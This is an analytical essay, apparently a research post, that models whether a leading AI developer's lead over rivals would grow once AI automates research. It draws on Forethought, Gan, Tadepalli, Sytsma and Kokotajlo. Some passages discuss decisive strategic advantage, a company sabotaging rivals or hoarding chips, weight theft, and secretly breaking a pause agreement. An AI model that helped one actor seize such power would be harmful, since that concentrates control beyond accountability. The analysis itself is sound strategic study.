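**Published ideas.** Anthropic built Claude 3 partly from public methods and tools. Automated researchers could spread such ideas faster by reading every new paper and testing the promising ones within days, whereas the RoseTTAFold team needed months. But companies might publish less. Human researchers publish partly to advance their careers, which AI systems don't have, so an AI system's discovery might stay in the company's internal records.

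Some public ideas also help the leader more. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger.

Copying would also have to keep pace with discovery. In the earlier example, where progress was ten times faster, rivals had to match each advance within about nine days to keep the gap from growing. A follower that needed a three-month training run to use a new idea could not do that, however quickly it understood the idea, unless training runs also became much shorter or most of the gains came from post-training.

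**Staff who move.** Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, including which experiments failed. Automation would weaken this cause more clearly than any other, because most of the detailed knowledge would be in the leader's models and internal records, which rivals couldn't get by hiring. People who still understood the overall direction of the research might become more valuable to a rival, but there would be fewer of them.

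Theft could partly reverse this. A rival that stole the parameters of the leader's best model would gain the leader's whole research workforce at once, limited only by the chips it had to run the model. Companies already try to prevent such theft. In 2024, Anthropic described granting access to its model infrastructure user by user, checking each access attempt, and protecting its most advanced models with two-party controls.

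**Training on a leader's outputs.** A more capable leader would produce better training data, and the follower's own AI systems could choose which questions to ask the leader's model. But a leader can withhold its best model, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

Even with access to the leader's model, a follower may find some skills hard to copy from its answers alone. Epoch AI cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that a follower usually has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to gain reasoning skills. Research judgement may be even harder to copy, because it can take weeks of experiments to find out whether a choice was good. A follower might therefore copy the leader's coding ability sooner than its ability to choose good experiments.

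Buying access to the leader's model as a research tool could matter much more after automation than it does now. A follower that paid to use the leader's best model would have AI researchers as good as the leader's, although perhaps fewer of them. The compounding hypothesis depends on the leader's better model doing better research, and that advantage would largely disappear if everyone could rent the same model.

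The leader would have good reasons not to sell access to its automated researchers. Access would help rivals catch up, and serving them would use chips that could otherwise run the leader's own research. Companies already make such trade-offs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to shut its video app, Sora, partly to free computing capacity for Spud. A leader might also sell an older model and keep a newer one for itself. The follower's rented researchers would then lag the leader's by however long it held the newer model back.

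Parallel work by companies with similar chips and budgets explains GPT-5.5's near-match with Mythos Preview better than copying does. This cause would probably outlast automation, because a company's chips would determine how many automated researchers it could run and how many experiments they could do. Two companies with similar chips and similar models would therefore have similar research workforces.

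The same change would put laboratories with fewer chips at a greater disadvantage. DeepSeek can now partly make up for its shortage of chips with talented people, but after automation, having fewer chips would also mean having fewer researchers. Ho also argues that frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

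Budgets can also change quickly. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion while OpenAI's position with business customers weakened. A leader whose better models raised revenue that quickly could soon afford more chips than its rivals, although it would have to wait for factories to make them.

Rivals can match an advance more easily once they know it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, partly because they knew the approach worked. Automated researchers could test many possible ways of reproducing an advance at once, as far as their chips allowed. But if the leader kept its advances internal, or made them faster than it released products, rivals would not hear about most of them. A leak or security incident might reveal that the leader had a far more capable system without revealing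 which changes had produced it.

| Cause of closeness | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it | Would it survive automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | AI systems read and test new papers within days | Companies publish less; training runs stay slow; some ideas favour those with more chips | Partly: existing ideas stay public, but fewer new ones may |
| Staff who move | The few people who know the leader's plans become more valuable | Most knowledge is in models and internal records | Mostly not, unless rivals steal models |
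| Training on a leader's outputs | The leader's model is a better teacher | The leader withholds its best model; research judgement is hard to copy | Only while the leader releases strong models |
| Buying access as a research tool | Rivals can rent researchers as good as the leader's | The leader stops selling, or sells an older model | Only while the leader sells; it could then matter more than now |
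| Similar chips and budgets | Chips determine the number of AI researchers | Better models bring the leader more revenue and more chips | Probably, among companies with similar resources |
| Knowing that something is possible | AI systems try many reconstructions at once | Advances stay internal or come too fast to copy | Partly, and only for advances that become known |

Today's closeness can predict future closeness only to the extent that its causes last. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed close largely because they have similar resources and work on similar problems at the same time. This doesn't require them to cooperate, so it could continue if both automate their research at about the same time. But the April 2026 cyber results show that one company can be months ahead in a particular skill while the two look level overall. If one company had such a lead in AI research, the near-tie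 on general benchmarks would be a poor guide to the gap after automation.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai depend more on the leaders' decisions. They have trailed by some months during a period when the leaders have usually sold their strongest models to the public soon after finishing them. If the leaders began keeping their best research models to themselves, the public lag could stay at four months while the gap between the models each company used for its own research grew much larger.

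## What growth theory says a fixed time lead becomes

If the leader shares nothing, its rival has to make every advance itself. If the two developers also have the same chips and go through the same stages of research, the time lead stays at three months, though the capability gap can grow.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time" once AI systems do the research, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a weaker claim, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). The equations economists use to describe research show when a lead would grow or last in this way.

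### Turning months into multiples

In the standard research law, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, more researchers produce faster progress, but researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies this law to a developer that has fully automated its research and gets no new chips. Its researchers are copies of its own AI, so every doubling of software doubles the research workforce.

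A doubled workforce raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^p, where p allows for duplicated work and for the need to run experiments. With Forethought's middle value for p, 0.3, that is a gain of about 23%. Harder ideas cut the pace by a factor of 2^(p/r), where r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Putting the two together gives

g = g0 × A^k, with k = p × (1 − 1/r)

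Here A is the level of software, g is its growth rate, and g0 is its growth rate when research becomes automated. We set A to 1 at that point. The exponent k is positive when r is above 1, zero when r equals 1 and negative when r is below 1.

The law describes one developer and has no rival in it. The result for two developers is a derivation from the law, and it assumes that both follow the same path with the follower L months behind. The follower is now where the leader was L months ago, so the gap between them is whatever growth the leader has managed in the last L months. Solving the equation gives a proportional gap of

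(1 + k × g × L)^(1/k)

where g is the leader's current growth rate. When k is zero, the gap is e^(g × L).

Suppose the time lead stays fixed at L months. If k is positive, the leader's growth rate keeps rising and the gap widens. If k is zero, the gap stays constant, and if k is negative, growth slows and the gap shrinks. The claim that a gap can only grow is therefore true in this model when r is above 1, and false otherwise.

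### Three months at ten times the pace

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, a three-month lead is half a doubling, which is the 1.4-fold gap from the earlier example.

Now suppose the leader automates its research three months before its rival and starts to progress ten times as fast, doubling its efficiency about every 18 days. In those three months the leader completes five doublings, while the rival only reaches the level at which the leader automated. The gap is then 2^5, or 32-fold. By the conversion used earlier, it has grown from about a twentieth of the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to about half of it. To make up the difference with hardware, the rival would need 32 times as many chips instead of 1.4 times as many.

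The outcome after the rival automates depends on r. In the table, both developers start automated research at ten times today's pace, three months apart, and p is 0.3. The values of r are 0.7 and 2.5, which Forethought uses to illustrate progress that fizzles out and progress that accelerates.

| Returns to research effort | Exponent k | Gap when the follower automates (month 3) | Gap at month 4 | Gap at month 12 |
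|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | −0.13 | 18-fold | 13-fold | 4-fold |
| r = 1 | 0 | 32-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| r = 2.5 | 0.18 | 230-fold | 5,500-fold | no finite value |

The gap is already large in every row at month 3 because the leader has spent three months working much faster than its rival. Even with r at 0.7, where progress slows from the first day, the gap a year later is larger than the initial 1.4-fold gap. The gap therefore depends on the size of the initial speed-up as well as on whether returns exceed 1. The speed-up would produce a large gap even if progress never accelerated again.

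In the last row, the formula gives an infinite level of software after 4.8 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects infinite progress. He treats such a date as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then.

### Checking the derivation

Forethought uses a simpler model that gives the same pattern without calculus. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, but twice as many researchers are writing them, so it takes three-quarters as long.

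Suppose a second developer starts three months later. At month 3 the leader has two researchers and the follower has one. At month 5 the leader has eight and the follower has two, and at month 7 the leader has 128 and the follower has four, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 32.

In the fizzling version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and therefore 1.5 times as long. The leader reaches eight researchers at 9.5 months and the follower at 12.5 months. They are then level for almost four months, until the leader doubles again. The leader's doublings come further apart each time, so the follower spends a growing share of its time level with the leader.

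*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies nearly the same mathematics to countries. In its example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same exponential rate, the American economy stays eight times as large. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the American economy grows faster and its share of the total keeps rising. The two economies start at different sizes on the same date, whereas the derivation starts from the same size on different dates.

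The result also doesn't depend much on the exact form of the law. Ord shows that progress can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, for example if the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A). The gap would still widen in that case, because the leader's growth rate would keep rising.

Ord focuses on the generation time, which is how long the loop takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. He argues that progress can head for infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero. If a generation always took three months, a three-month lead would equal one generation of improvement. That improvement could still be very large, and Ord warns that such a loop makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap to a rival a few months behind.

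He also points out that A in these models usually measures how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run. A 32-fold gap in A therefore means 32 times as many researchers of the same quality. Ord thinks this is roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making each researcher more intelligent. But the leader's products might look less than 32 times better to an ordinary user, because a larger research workforce is useful mainly for research.

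### The lead compared with the length of the speed-up

A three-month lead can produce very different gaps depending on how long the fast period lasts. Suppose that automated research makes software a million times more efficient, which is about 20 doublings, at a steady pace and then stops producing gains. If the climb takes three months, the leader finishes as the follower starts, and the gap peaks at a millionfold. If it takes a year, the leader gets at most five doublings ahead, a 32-fold gap. If it takes five years, the gap peaks at twofold.

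The gap therefore depends on the length of the lead as a fraction of the length of the speed-up. With steady growth, a lead that is a quarter as long as the speed-up puts the leader ahead by a quarter of the doublings. If progress accelerates, the leader gets further ahead than that, because more than a quarter of the doublings happen in the fastest quarter of the speed-up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise argue, in an analysis of slow and fast takeoffs, that a slower takeoff could give competitors enough time to bring their own systems up to speed.

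The relevant lead is the time between one developer automating its research and the other doing so. A company could have the better model and still automate later because it chose to keep people in charge of more decisions.

A ceiling on software progress lets the follower close in, as in the earlier thousand-fold example, and the gap starts to shrink as soon as the follower is growing faster than the leader. Forethought's model has such a ceiling, and it assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress starts to slow when r drops below 1, long before software stops improving. If r starts at 1.2, this happens after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If r starts at 2.4, it happens after a little over half of them.

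The ceiling limits how long the leader stays far ahead, but the leader could still use that time. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* lists ways a company might hold on to a temporary lead, including buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging its rivals. It also considers whether a company could outproduce everyone else. A company starting with $1 trillion of factories and machines would have to double them every month for nine months to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Tom Davidson, who wrote the paper, originally thought physical capital probably wouldn't grow that fast. He later added that it seemed more plausible if the company could first complete a software intelligence explosion.

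### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs

The argument that Sytsma credits to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo starts from a gradual takeoff. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) accepts his opponents' picture of the future, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster and many competing groups share in the progress.

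He began with military history, arguing that at several points in the last 300 years the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year advantage would take between about four months and three years to build.

He then argued that one project could get that far ahead without producing more ideas than all the others combined, because it would have its own secret ideas as well as the public ones available to every project. He expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He put the chance that a gradual takeoff would give some project a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

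Kokotajlo later withdrew an important step, in which he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead. He compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart. This matches the derivation above, with distance as the capability gap and seconds as the time lead.

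If the leader finds only 10% of its ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public sources, however, its lead in time shrinks dramatically as general progress speeds up. Yudkowsky made a very similar point about how much of its own progress a group produces. Kokotajlo judged, without calculating it, that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still have enough for a decisive advantage.

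The top two companies are probably zero to three months apart, less than the four months his thresholds require even at a hundredfold speed-up. The best Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, which meets the threshold at a hundredfold speed-up but not at tenfold. His thresholds also assume that all technology speeds up, including weapons and factories, but a company that had automated only its own software research would not have sped those up.

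### How big and how fast

The size of the gap depends on how much faster automated research would be, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is one of the few attempts to estimate this. The researchers define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips constant and assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress. They then run many simulations, drawing the values of four quantities at random each time.

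| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in pace from a larger workforce, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes more than three years of progress in a year or less, and in about 20% it makes more than ten. Over four months, the chances are about 40% for three years of progress and 10% for ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, including the contribution of more and better chips. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5.

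The four-month figures are the most useful for thinking about leads. Forethought did not model a rival, but we can add one. In its simulations, the pace of progress either falls throughout or rises and then falls, so the fastest three consecutive months of any four-month period contain at least three-quarters of the progress. On Forethought's numbers, there is around a 40% chance that the leader makes three years of progress in four months. If it does, a rival three months behind on the same path will at some point trail by more than two years of progress. A rival two weeks behind would at some point trail by at least four months of progress, which is about as far as the best open-weight models trail the frontier now.

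This calculation leaves out everything the follower could learn from the leader and assumes that both have equal chips. It is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast, at least for companies with similar resources.

Forethought's researchers also call the model extremely basic and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They acknowledge that it extrapolates from trends in research effort and efficiency without describing how AI systems would improve their successors, and that the distance to the ceiling is largely guesswork. They assume that the number of chips does not increase, which makes the results too cautious, and that more effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past, which may make them too bold. They also assume that extra thinking can partly substitute for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates support that assumption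 in one version of their analysis and contradict it in another.

Two variations made less difference than we might expect. In the first, the developer had to retrain its models from scratch and used some of its software gains to shorten the training runs. This hardly changed the chances of making three or ten years of progress in one year.

In the second, AI sped up research gradually over five years before reaching full automation. The chance of three years of progress in a year was again about 60%, but the chance of ten years rose from about 20% to about 30%. The researchers suspect the increase came from also raising the starting values for r and for the distance to the ceiling. A gradual start matters more for the lead. With research running at twice the present pace, a three-month lead would be a twofold gap instead of a 1.4-fold one, so the gap would start widening well before anyone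 had fully automated research.

### Tasks left to people

Economists often object that automating most of a process does not speed up the whole process much, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest and take up a growing share of the time. If this happened in AI research, the leader's speed-up would be small, and its lead would produce only a small gap.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests this idea. It divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. The paper separates the two because the standard law implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Under that law, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original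 GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more and more tasks, so the developer gains no additional researchers. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up in the long run.

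The tasks left to humans limit research output less when extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. In his main case, Tadepalli assumes that it can to a moderate extent. His formula then limits total output to about six times what the human researchers could produce alone if AI does half of the tasks, and about 370 times if AI does 90%, however many AI workers there are. If extra work on one task cannot make up for too little on another at all, the limits are two and ten times.

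We can use these limits to check the 32-fold example, which needed research to run ten times as fast. Forethought assumes that parallel researchers duplicate so much work that a tenfold pace takes about 46 times the research output. In Tadepalli's main case, a developer with plenty of AI labour could reach that output with people still doing about 22% of the tasks. If doing more of one task could not make up for doing less of another, people could be doing only about 2%. Neither case requires AI to do every task, so the objection weakens the argument for large gaps only moderately in the main case, but a great deal if tasks can't make up for one another.

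Tadepalli then estimates whether capability and efficiency are each progressing fast enough. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. In his main estimate, the return for capability is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold of 1, and the return for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), barely above it. The uncertainty is large for both.

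Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and in 49% of them both returns were above 1. He says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the smaller of the two returns in 80% of the draws. The human tasks that the objection focuses on are therefore less likely to be the main obstacle than how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run.

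The smaller return in Tadepalli's model corresponds to r in the derivation. Its median is 0.99, which makes k approximately zero, so the gap between two developers would stay roughly the same size after the initial speed-up. The gap would widen in nearly half of the draws and shrink in the others. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

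Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could slow both developers down and keep the gap smaller than the model predicts. It also counts an AI system with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency. A leader whose systems consistently chose better experiments than its rival's might pull ahead faster than the model allows. The model also assumes that people always keep some share of the work, however small, and Tadepalli says that studying full automation would take a different model.

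## Models of a leader and a follower who learns from it

In the growth equations, the follower had to make every advance itself. Real followers also learn from the leader, through published ideas, new staff and the leader's AI models. Two economic models from 2026 include this copying. They give different results for how far a leader can get ahead, largely because they use different copying speeds.

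### Own research plus a share of the gap

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. The country behind might break the agreement in secret, and the time it needed to catch up would be the time the other country had to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, therefore starts with an equation for the follower:

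follower's pace = a + δ × G

Here a is the pace of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. A wider gap leaves more to copy, so the follower advances faster the further behind it is.

If the leader moves at a steady pace v, the gap widens by v each month and narrows by a + δ × G. It stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

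settled gap = (v − a) / δ

If the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone, the settled gap is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes the leader. If the leader advances faster, the gap approaches the settled level and stays there.

If the leader stops altogether, the follower draws level after

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × G / a)

The follower's own research closes the same amount of the gap every month, but copying closes less and less because there is less left to copy. A follower that depends on copying therefore takes longer than its lag to catch up, while one that copies nothing and has been keeping pace takes a time equal to its lag.

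### When the leader speeds up tenfold

Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying. If we measure capability in months of the leader's present progress, the leader gains 1 unit a month and the gap is 6 units. To keep pace, the follower must gain 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying, which is about 13% of the gap. By Gan's formula, the follower would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

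Now suppose that automated research makes the leader ten times as fast. The outcome depends on what else speeds up.

| What else speeds up tenfold | Settled gap (units) | Growth in the gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 6 | – | 6 months | 12 months |
| Nothing else | 73.5 | 12-fold | 7.4 months | 29 months |
| The follower's own research | 60 | 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
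| Copying | 7.4 | 1.2-fold | 22 days | 2.9 months |
| Both | 6 | none | 18 days | 1.2 months |

If nothing else speeds up, the gap grows about twelvefold while the lag grows only about 1.2-fold. If software efficiency doubles every six months at the old pace, the gap grows from one doubling to about 12, a nearly 5,000-fold difference in efficiency.

If the follower's own research speeds up but its copying doesn't, the lag stays at six months and the gap grows tenfold. This is the fixed time lead in the growth equations. With a starting lag of three months instead of six, the gap is 32-fold, as before.

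If the follower's copying and its own research both speed up as much as the leader does, the gap stays the same and the lag falls to a tenth of its former length. This is the persistence hypothesis. The follower in this example gets most of its progress from copying, so faster copying helps it far more than faster research of its own.

The gap takes time to reach these levels. If copying stays at its old speed, the gap moves halfway there in about five months and nine-tenths of the way in about 17 months. If copying is ten times as fast, the gap moves halfway in 16 days.

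The lag in months is misleading while this happens. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows about fourfold in two and a half months. But by then the follower has just reached the level at which the leader sped up, so its lag has fallen from six months to two and a half. The lag then lengthens again and is back at six months about a year after the speed-up, when the gap is ten times its original size. Judged by the lag alone, the follower would seem to be catching up during the first two and a half months, when it was falling behind faster than ever.

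Gan's follower copies from the leader's true frontier, but a real follower can mostly copy only what the leader has released or leaked. We can add this to the equation by assuming the leader keeps each advance secret for some number of months. The settled lag then grows by the same number of months, whatever the pace of progress. If the leader waits three months and everything runs ten times as fast, the follower's lag is 3.6 months instead of 18 days, and the gap is six times its original size. Secrecy therefore matters more as progress speeds up, even if the follower's copying speeds up just as much.

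### Where the 81% comes from

Gan calculates the share of a follower's progress that comes from copying, rather than measuring it. The inputs are a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, both judgements from a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. If a follower needs 12 months to catch up, the share is 94% for a four-month lag, about 80% for a six-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

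Gan's full version lets research speed up over time. When fitted to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, it gives a δ of 10.6% a month, and copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and the share "model-implied, not directly measured". Measuring the catch-up time would require a leader to stop for months while its rivals carried on.

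The fit also implies that the follower's own research is very slow, at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. In Gan's model, quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace, so a follower this slow would have 1.7% of the leader's chips. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips would run at about 32% of the leader's pace. If the best Chinese developers are closer to that, Gan's figures probably overstate how much those developers depend on copying.

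A follower that copies nothing could also stay six months behind if it has the research capacity that the leader had six months ago, which requires half the leader's chips in Gan's calibration. Such a follower would catch up in six months, compared with 12 for the heavy copier. With as many chips as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. We therefore cannot infer from the lag alone how much a follower copies, and automation would affect the two kinds of follower differently. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to stay close mainly by doing similar work in parallel, so they probably resemble the independent follower more than the copier.

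*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives some evidence from public rankings that developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors. It uses data from LM Arena, where users vote between models' answers, and OpenRouter, a service through which people use many companies' models. The paper also found that developers keep advantages in particular categories, and that more and more models crowd together near the top.

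This fits Gan's equation, in which a follower gains more when the gap is wider but never quite closes it. However, a developer could improve in a weak category because it copied others, because it moved its own researchers there, or because its unusually low score was partly bad luck. The pattern alone doesn't show which of these happened, and they have different implications for the gaps after automation. The data also come from a period when people did most of the research.

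### The gap in Gan's own takeoff

The tenfold example assumes a single jump in pace. In Gan's calibrated race, the leader instead keeps speeding up over the 18 months between a system that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Chips double every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. AI also becomes ten times as productive at research over the 18 months. By the end, the leader is moving about 28 times as fast as at the start.

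The follower's own research speeds up for the same reasons, but δ stays at 10.6% a month. Capability is an index that goes from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. When we run the equation with Gan's parameters, the follower starts at −0.06 and has reached only about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1. The capability gap has grown about elevenfold, though the time lag has shrunk from six months to about five.

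The gap never settles, because the leader speeds up faster than the follower can adjust. At 10.6% a month, the gap takes about six and a half months to move halfway to its settled level, while the leader covers the whole second half of the index in about three. Gan calculates that throughout this race the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up, far longer than its five-month lag.

Gan considers a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but continue to add chips. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated a year later and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. A leader that relied on its capability gap would therefore become less secure each month.

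Gan also calculates that halving δ would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add 1.3 months. Those figures depend on the assumption that the follower gets four-fifths of its progress by copying, so they are of little use for estimating the catch-up time of a rival that mostly works independently.

### RAND's model of rival economies

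Sytsma models two economic blocs that produce goods using capital, people and AI systems that can do any job a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its head start is self-reinforcing, so that the income gap keeps growing and the follower cannot close it in time to matter.

He tracks how good each bloc's AI is (technology), how widely its economy uses AI (deployment) and how much computing hardware it has. The gaps are logarithms of ratios. For the technology gap, the equation is

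yearly change in the technology gap = φ + λ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap)

The term φ is a temporary head start, and β is how much the leader's AI improves from wider use. If there is too little hardware, only the deployment it can support counts.

The feedback term λ determines how the size of the technology gap affects its growth. When λ is negative, copying shrinks the gap by a fixed proportion each year, as in Gan's equation. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. When λ is positive, a larger technology lead grows faster, which Sytsma treats as the mark of an intelligence explosion.

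The other two gaps, in deployment and hardware, add further feedback. Better technology encourages wider deployment, with strength ρ, and higher income pays for more hardware, with strength μ. Deployment and hardware also have their own feedback terms, λz and λh. Sytsma always makes these negative, so both gaps tend to close if nothing else widens them.

Whether an early lead fades depends on these strengths and not on the size of the lead. When hardware is plentiful, the lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

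- λ + λz is below zero
- λ × λz is greater than β × ρ

Any positive λ breaks the second condition, because λz is negative and so their product is too. But a negative λ doesn't guarantee that the lead fades. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, λ and λz are both −0.2, so technology and deployment leads would each halve in about three and a half years on their own. Learning from use (β) and the effect of technology on deployment (ρ) are very strong, both at 0.9. Their product is 0.81, while the product of λ and λz is 0.04. The gap in income then widens for decades without an intelligence explosion.

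A shortage of hardware can hold the leader back. In another of Sytsma's cases, all three gaps would shrink by about 15% a year on their own, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware this would diverge, since 0.0225 is less than 0.08. When hardware is short, the main condition becomes

λ × (λh + μ) is greater than β × μ

Sytsma sets μ to 0.05 in this case, which gives 0.015 against 0.010, so the lead fades. If μ were 0.07, the figures would be 0.012 and 0.014, and the lead would grow. So a leader that spends enough of its extra income on chips can turn a shortage that was slowing it down into an advantage over a poorer rival.

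### How Sytsma chose the range for λ

Sytsma let λ take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 rather than estimating it. Research on ordinary research and development usually assumes that it loses about 15% of its value a year, and he doubled that rate to set the lower end, to allow for faster diffusion of AI.

For the upper end, he used Forethought's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress would matter for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after the follower had copied what it could. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 gives 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5.

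The upper end depends heavily on the quarter, which is the share of the leader's extra progress that the follower fails to copy. Sytsma chose that value "for simplicity". The upper end would be zero if the follower copied everything and 2.1 if it copied nothing.

The calculation also confuses two kinds of growth that the equation keeps separate, a fixed yearly gain and a gain proportional to the current lead. If one bloc's software improves four times as fast as its rival's, its lead grows by a fixed amount on the logarithmic scale each year, however large the lead is. In the equation, λ multiplies the current lead, so a bigger lead grows faster. The two growth rates are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. With λ at its upper end of 0.5, the gap grows more slowly than the speed-up implies for smaller leads and faster for larger ones.

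Copying is much slower in Sytsma's model than in Gan's. In Gan's model, a δ of 10.6% a month halves a gap in six and a half months if nothing else changes. Sytsma's fastest rate, −0.30 a year, takes 2.3 years. The difference is partly reasonable, since an economy absorbs technology more slowly than an AI developer copies a training method. But it means that the two models assume very different amounts of help for the follower.

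### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to higher productivity either quickly or slowly. He drew the other uncertain quantities independently, each from a range in which every value was equally likely. He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's.

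Averaged over all the settings, the lead faded in about 21% of runs, and the income gap reached a hundredfold in about 51%. In the remaining 28%, the gap was on a path to widen but stayed below a hundredfold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, a much smaller gap than the label "divergent" suggests.

The extreme runs had the following drivers:

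| Driver | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Share of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive λ (intelligence explosion) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income paying for more hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Deployment and learning from use | 2 | 0.1% |

The share of diverging runs is high largely because of the range used for λ. A uniform draw between −0.30 and 0.50 is positive 62.5% of the time, and every positive λ leads to divergence under Sytsma's conditions. So about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have diverged whatever the other numbers were. If the lower end were about −1.3 a year, the speed of Gan's copying, only about 28% of draws would be positive. Sytsma presents the results as patterns under deep uncertainty, not as forecasts, and the 51% is not a probability that any bloc will dominate.

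In this model, the leader and follower can diverge without an intelligence explosion. About 1,500 draws should have had a negative λ, which means no intelligence explosion and technology leads that tend to shrink on their own. Roughly 840 of these runs converged, and no others did. That leaves about 650, more than four in ten, that diverged. Only 82 of those 650, about one in eight, reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

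In this model, how close the race was at the start had little effect on whether the gap grew or shrank. The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs for every head start. A longer head start made very large gaps more common. With quick investment, the leader reached a hundredfold gap in 46% of runs after a 3-month head start and in 62% after a 24-month one. With slow investment, the figures were 39% and 58%.

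These gaps also take much longer to appear than those in the growth equations. Runs with a positive λ took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold difference in income, and the others usually took longer. A developer's software might pull far ahead in months while its country's income changed much more slowly, because factories, power stations and workplaces would have to adapt.

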